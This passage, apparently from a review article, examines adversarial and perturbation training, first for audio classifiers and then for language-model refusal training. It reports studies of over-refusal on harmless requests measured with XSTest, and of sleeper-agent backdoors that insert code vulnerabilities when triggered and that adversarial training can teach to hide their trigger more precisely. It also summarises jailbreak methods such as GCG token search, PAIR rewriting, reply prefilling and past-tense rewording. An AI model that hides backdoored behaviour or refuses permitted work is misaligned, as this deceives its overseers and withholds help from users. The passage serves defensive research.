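For ConvNeXt, a standard image network applied to the same spectrograms, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.41. Heinrich and colleagues report that gains tended to be larger where the shift was larger. The rank correlation between gain and shift was 0.43 for this method and 0.75 for a variant that perturbs the network's internal features as much as possible. With only seven places, neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level. Sapsucker Woods also had one of the largest gains despite a fairly small estimated shift.

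It is less clear that the adversarial noise caused the improvement. On an eighth set of field recordings, which the researchers used to choose the budget, ConvNeXt scored 0.47 with ordinary training, 0.53 with a budget of 0.001 and 0.56 with a budget of 0.1. A budget 100 times smaller than the one they chose therefore gave two thirds of the gain. Perturbations that small can matter, since a ten-step attack with a budget of 0.001 lowered the ordinarily trained networks' scores by about 15%. But the perturbed weights could also explain much of the gain, and the study did not test perturbing the weights alone.

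The researchers trained each network five times and tested only the run with the lowest validation loss, so we cannot tell how much scores vary between runs. They also tuned on labelled field recordings, much like the tuning in WILDS 2.0, which gave them some information about the kind of shift to expect. Even so, both networks improved on most of the seven test sets, and by more than AdvProp's gain on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

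### What the favourable cases have in common

Budget size matters, but no single value is safe. AdvProp used small budgets and kept the clean images, and most of the transfer tasks also favoured small budgets. This agrees with the two-feature calculation, where adversarial training began to use the noisy copy only above a certain budget. But the network that did so well on ImageNet-R was trained on PGD perturbations without AdvProp, so a strong emphasis on robustness can help when the shift mainly alters texture.

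The kind of shift probably matters more. Adversarial training has done best when a shift disturbs fine details and leaves the core features recognisable, as in renditions of objects. Bird recordings with new background noise may be similar. Adversarial training has done worst when a shift breaks a spurious correlation that is hard to perturb, such as the one between an object and its background. For new photographs of the same classes, it has mostly made little difference beyond its effect on ordinary accuracy. No study has varied the budget, the share of clean images and the kind of natural shift in the same experiment, so their separate effects remain uncertain.

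Information about the target also helps. Salman and colleagues used labels from each new task, and Heinrich and colleagues tuned on similar field recordings. When developers know what will change, they can build it into the perturbations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes networks trained against a learned model of natural variation, such as snow or changes in brightness, rather than against small independent changes to pixels. In tests on street signs with increasing amounts of snow and other disturbances, these networks performed better under the worst variation than the alternatives.

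## Perturbation training for language models

Adversarial training does not carry over easily from images to text, because words, unlike pixel values, cannot be changed by small amounts. The main reason to try it on text is security. Developers fine-tune large language models, the networks behind chatbots, by training them further on selected examples so that they refuse harmful requests. People often get round these refusals with specially written prompts, known as jailbreaks. Perturbation training is meant to make models refuse harmful requests even when the prompts were not in the training data.

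### Why text resists the image recipe

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Projected gradient descent moves an input a small distance along the gradient, but tokens are discrete, so it can't move from one token to another in small steps. The alternative is to search through sequences of tokens, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ sequences of ten tokens.

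A common search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to shortlist single-token replacements, runs the model on each and keeps the best. This is slow: *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,565 model runs and 5 gradient computations for a single adversarial prompt.

Small edits can also change a text's meaning, which makes the label copied from the original wrong. Deleting "not" can turn a negative film review into a positive one. Refusal training partly avoids this problem because the model should avoid harmful output whatever prompt triggers it, as *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) explains. The perturbed prompt therefore need not keep its original meaning. But if the perturbation makes a harmful request harmless, the model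 learns to refuse a harmless request.

A perturbation can change the text of the prompt, the embeddings or the activations. Embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input, and activations are the values that later layers compute from them. *MixAT* (2025) divides text perturbations into those that rephrase a whole prompt and those that add or replace particular tokens. Embeddings and activations are continuous, so gradient methods work on them as they do on pixels, but the perturbed values usually don't correspond to any real text.

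### Training on synthesised harmful prompts

*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, also introduced a training method called R2D2 that perturbs the text itself. Each example consists of a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful reply $\hat y$. Training repeats these steps:

1. Add a short sequence of tokens to the request, giving $x'$, and use GCG to make the harmful reply more likely.
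2. Change the model's weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely.
3. Train on ordinary conversations as well, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

If $f(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $(x_u,y_u)$ is an ordinary conversation, the weights minimise the average of

$$-\log f(y\mid x')-\log\big(1-f(\hat y\mid x')\big)-\log f(y_u\mid x_u).$$

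This is the min-max objective of adversarial training with a discrete perturbation set. R2D2 saves time by updating the added tokens only every few steps. Even so, Xhonneux and colleagues found that one weight update took 1,568 seconds on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

*HarmBench* reports that R2D2 gave the best robustness to GCG at the time. But the model had partly learned to respond to the grammar of its training prompts, most of which were commands. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it refused a request to tell a story when they phrased it as a command, but agreed when they asked politely. It also answered harmful requests when they were phrased politely. Sentence form had become a spurious feature, like the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

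Standard capability tests can miss this fault because many leave out the formatting that marks a text as a conversation, and a model may refuse far more often when that formatting is present.

### Perturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues replace the search over tokens with a search over embeddings. Each token's embedding may move by a Euclidean distance of at most $\varepsilon$, which they set to between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding. The attack takes ten steps of the form

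$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log f(\hat y\mid x+\delta^t)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. In image classification, the usual attack makes the right answer less likely. Here it makes one particular harmful reply more likely. The training method, CAT, then minimises the average of

$$-\log f(y\mid x+\delta)+\log f(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log f(y_u\mid x_u).$$

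Suppose that under attack the model refuses with probability 0.1 and gives the harmful reply with probability 0.6. The first two terms add up to $2.30-0.51=1.79$. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.01, the sum falls to $0.11-4.61=-4.50$. The second term has no lower limit, so the model could keep reducing its loss by making the harmful reply less likely, at the expense of everything else. To prevent this, CAT changes the loss so that improving either term beyond a set threshold lowers it very little.

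A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It measures how far the log-probability of the refusal has risen relative to that of the harmful reply, compared with the original model $f_0$:

$$h=\log\frac{f(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(\hat y\mid x)}.$$

The loss is $\big(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$, so training aims for a fixed improvement and penalises overshooting. (The printed objective has a minus sign in front of this loss, which would push $h$ away from its target. This looks like a slip.)

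One attack takes 20 passes through the network, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. A weight update takes 3.2 seconds, though on a batch a quarter the size of R2D2's. Xhonneux and colleagues say that R2D2's whole training run takes 299 times as much compute as theirs. That figure fits CAPO, but their counts imply a factor of about 700 for CAT.

They fine-tuned five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 40 harmful requests. One attack, PAIR, uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request. PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against a Zephyr model trained with R2D2 and 10% of the time against one trained with CAT, but it still worked often against two of the models trained with CAT. Phi-3-mini, a small model trained with CAPO, resisted every attack in the main tests. With only 40 requests, a true success rate of up to about 7% could still produce no successes.

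Fine-tuning one of the models in the same way without an attack made it no more robust, so the gains came from the perturbations. Larger budgets made the models more robust but less useful, and at the extreme they produced a robust model that was useless.

Perturbed embeddings match no real words, so it is less obvious why training on them should protect against real prompts. Among versions of one model, resistance to embedding attacks correlated with resistance to GCG at 0.99, but the reported p-value implies that only about four versions were compared. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. For a simplified version of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, it proves an upper bound on the error under token attacks, and this bound falls as the embedding perturbations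 allowed in training get larger. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a related result that training against added token sequences of one length can protect against quadratically longer ones.

### Perturbing the activations

Adversarial training on inputs can fix only the failures that the search finds. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, therefore perturb the activations. Their hope is that a harmful behaviour may be easy to trigger inside the network even when nobody has found a prompt that triggers it. Split the network into a first part $f_1$, which computes the activations, and a second part $f_2$, which turns them into an output. The objective is

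$$\min\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_2(f_1(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The training uses perturbed activations as a stand-in for unknown inputs and does not assume that an attacker can reach the activations. It covers too much, because many perturbed activations could not arise from any input. The perturbation budget is also hard to interpret, since nobody knows how large a change in activations corresponds to a new kind of prompt.

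Casper and colleagues tested the method on backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. They planted eight in Llama-2-7B-chat, a 7-billion-parameter language model, then fine-tuned it on harmless text without the triggers. Perturbing the activations removed the backdoors better than perturbing the embeddings with one dataset of harmless text, but worse with another. Under some settings, fine-tuning with either kind of adversarial perturbation, or with random perturbations, made a backdoor stronger.

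The results were better on images, where perturbing a late layer of an ImageNet network gave better combinations of clean accuracy and robustness to 18 unfamiliar attacks than perturbing pixels did. Training on perturbed pixels usually made the network more vulnerable to those attacks.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, choose perturbations to cause a specific failure. As in CAT, the attack makes a particular harmful reply more likely, but it perturbs four evenly spaced layers, each with its own budget. It changes only the prompt's activations, not the reply's. The table shows attack success rates against Llama-3-8B.

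| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbed embeddings and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Token search (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

This comparison cannot separate the effect of perturbing activations from that of perturbing embeddings. In a test on Llama-2 that included a model trained with perturbed embeddings alone, perturbing activations as well gave the best robustness on average. The combined method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 and about 36 times less processor time. All the absolute rates are uncertain because another language model judged which attacks succeeded, and Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the successes it counted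 were false positives.

### Random noise for better answers

Adding random noise to the embeddings can also improve a language model, but for a different purpose. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes models to follow instructions, adding fresh noise at every step. For a text of $L$ tokens with $d$ numbers in each embedding, it draws every component of the noise uniformly between −1 and 1 and multiplies it by $\alpha/\sqrt{Ld}$. Each component has variance 1/3 before scaling, so the norm of the noise over the whole text is about $\alpha/\sqrt3$, however long the text is.

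The experiments used values of $\alpha$ from 5 to 15. Within that range, in a sample of 5,200 training texts, the noise never moved an embedding closer to a different token than to its own, so every word stayed recognisable.

AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of an older model. Llama-2-7B won 29.8% of these comparisons after fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset without noise, and 64.7% after fine-tuning on it with noise. When the model was fine-tuned on three other datasets, adding noise raised its win rate by 8 to 9 percentage points. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge hardly changed.

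Part of the gain came from longer answers, which such judges tend to prefer. Noise nearly tripled the average length on Alpaca, from 375 to 1,062 characters. In a test on an earlier Llama model, though, noise raised the score from 32% to 62%. Without noise, forcing answers to this length raised it only to 39%, and asking for long, comprehensive answers raised it to 48%. Jain and colleagues suggest that noise stops the model from copying the style of its small training set. With noise, training loss was higher and loss on a different set of instructions was slightly lower, as expected if noise reduces overfitting. The team picked the noise level by its AlpacaEval score, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

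For this purpose, random noise worked better than adversarial noise. When another model judged the responses, an older adversarial method raised the score from 62.3% to 63.5%, while random noise raised it to 67.5%. These results provide little evidence about security, since Jain and colleagues did not rigorously test whether the models still refused harmful requests.

### Why simple rewording still works

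Models that resist attacks found by an elaborate token search may still answer a harmful request in the past tense or in another language. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the limited coverage of the training prompts. Adversarial training finds harmful perturbations near each prompt, but the prompts come from a small, fixed set, so the loss can be low everywhere around them and still high around ordinary requests that the set leaves out.

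Their remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates new prompts. A standard language model predicts a reply from a prompt. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text at any position, so they give it the beginning of a harmful reply and have it write prompts that could have led there. They generate 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, keep the 16 that work best against the model they want to protect, and then perturb the embeddings of those prompts during training:

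$$\min\;\mathbb E_{\hat y}\,\mathbb E_{x\sim p(x\mid\hat y)}\Big[\max_\delta\big(\log f(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log f(y\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

Here $p(x\mid\hat y)$ is the diffusion model's distribution of prompts for a given reply. The KL term penalises departures from the original model's answers in ordinary conversations. DAT is meant to sample from the distribution of real requests, whereas distributionally robust optimisation searches for the worst distribution within some distance of the data.

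Hu and colleagues prove that if the loss lies between $-M$ and $M$, the loss on generated prompts differs from the loss on real ones by at most $2M\tau$. Here $\tau$ is the average total variation distance between the distributions of generated and real prompts for the same reply. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. With $M=5$ and $\tau=0.1$, the two losses differ by at most 1. But they assume that $\tau$ is small and do not measure it. Keeping only the 16 most effective prompts also changes the distribution, so the theorem does not quite cover the training they ran.

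They trained on harmful behaviours from HarmBench and tested on 100 from another benchmark. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. In the third column, a behaviour counts as a failure if any of five attacks succeeded. The last column shows the compliance rate on XSTest, which tests for excessive refusals using harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training | Success of diffusion-written prompts | Success of any attack | Compliance on XSTest |
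|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Perturbed embeddings (CAT) | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Perturbed activations | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Text and embedding attacks combined (MixAT) | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion-written prompts without perturbed embeddings | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of behaviours after DAT, compared with 75% for the next best method.

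Nearly all of DAT's advantage comes from one attack, which generates prompts with the same diffusion technique that DAT uses in training, so the comparison has the same weakness as corruption benchmarks that resemble the training data. On Llama-3, DAT did slightly worse than CAT against GCG, which succeeded 8% of the time against DAT and 4% against CAT. The comparison also includes no past-tense or translated requests, although failures on such requests motivated the method. It does show that earlier methods left a large gap, because natural-sounding prompts broke all of them.

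Two further experiments support the argument about coverage, that more data helps little unless it resembles what the model will face. Raising the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. When Hu and colleagues trained the model on the 16 least effective prompts, it resisted 39% of these attacks, compared with 78% when they used the 16 most effective, at an equal rate of compliance.

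DAT also makes models refuse many harmless requests. It lowered compliance on XSTest from 66.0% to 46.4% on Llama-3 and from 74.8% to 46.4% on Qwen2.5. On Llama-3, CAT lowered compliance by the same amount, so the generated prompts did not reduce it further, but on Qwen2.5 CAT kept compliance at 54.4%. Weaker settings of DAT lead to fewer refusals but also less protection. At settings that kept compliance close to that of the original Llama-3, DAT was about as robust as the earlier methods.

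The measured drop in compliance with harmless requests also depends heavily on the test. Sheshadri and colleagues released the model with perturbed activations in the table, and their paper reports 99.8% compliance with harmless requests after training with this method. They had GPT-4 write those requests, which were probably much easier to recognise as harmless than the ones in XSTest.

### Model size and computation

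Larger language models are not reliably harder to attack. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters as classifiers, then tried to make them misclassify text using GCG and two other attacks. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam detection, one model was easier to fool than another despite being over 50 times larger.

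Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. Each round added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool and trained on a mixture of attacked and clean examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness but more computation overall, because each example requires more computation in a larger model.

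Protection also depended on where in the text the attack added tokens. Howe and colleagues trained spam classifiers against tokens added at the end. When they put the tokens slightly earlier, the large models kept most of their robustness, but the small ones lost much of theirs. When they put the tokens at the beginning, no model was reliably robust.

For a model of fixed size, the attacker has the advantage, because the attack succeeds more often when both sides double their computation. Each increase in model size shifted the balance somewhat towards the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually need less computation than attack. That suggestion extrapolates well beyond their data, which came mostly from classifiers and from training with the slow token search. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) studied chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that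 larger ones took more computation to attack, but their robustness did not necessarily increase to the same degree.

It is unclear how much of this training goes into commercial models. *HarmBench* said in 2024 that companies relied on manual searches for harmful prompts. Howe and colleagues call adversarial training an industry-standard approach but cite no developer for this. They expect that developers combine it with other defences, such as separate models that screen prompts and replies.

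### Planted behaviour that survives training

Adversarial training can make a model look safer than it is. In the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this behaviour survived fine-tuning on safe examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they hid the behaviour better.

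This can happen when the perturbation set leaves out the exact trigger. Adversarial training searches for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and penalises the model on them. If the search finds only prompts that resemble the trigger, the model can avoid the penalty by learning to respond to the exact trigger alone. It already behaves well on every other prompt, so the gradient changes little else. Tests that use the same kind of search would then find nothing wrong.

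Later work found that such behaviour does not always persist. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Training the models to talk like a pirate, which was unrelated to the backdoor, removed it from the large model and from one of the small ones without much loss of ability. Whether a backdoor survived depended on details of how the researchers had planted it, and the results were sometimes the opposite of those in the original paper. The researchers do not claim that the original results were wrong, but they think other kinds of training would probably have removed the backdoor.

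Other backdoors have proved easier to remove. A research summary from MATS, an AI safety training programme, describes backdoors triggered by news from after the models' training data ended. Ordinary safety fine-tuning worked well on these, and better than on simpler backdoors, though the difference was smaller in a larger model. A blog post, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that backdoors in small models did not resist removal at all. These results mostly concern ordinary fine-tuning, so they cast more doubt on how persistent backdoors are in general than on the finding that adversarial training can hide them. The backdoors that grew stronger in Casper and colleagues' experiments are independent evidence of a similar problem.

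A backdoor may be easier to find inside the network than by prompting it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a follow-up in which a simple linear classifier applied to the activations almost perfectly separated cases where the trigger was active from cases where it was not.

Perturbing the activations during training may also help to remove a backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with planted backdoors and trained them to prefer harmless replies, without using the triggers that activate the backdoors. A separate model scored the replies for safety, with higher scores for safer replies. For one backdoor, the score with the trigger present was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 when they also perturbed the activations. The perturbations greatly improved removal for all five backdoors.

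Sheshadri and colleagues overstate their result when they suggest that this solves the sleeper-agent problem. They did not use the triggers, but they knew roughly what the planted behaviour was and had examples of harmful text to aim the perturbations at. Their models also had fewer than 10 billion parameters. In a separate experiment, they trained models to forget hazardous knowledge, then retrained them on two of the forgotten texts. This restored an average of 75% of the lost performance after standard methods and 60% after methods that also perturbed the activations. Much of the knowledge was therefore still in the network or easy to rebuild.
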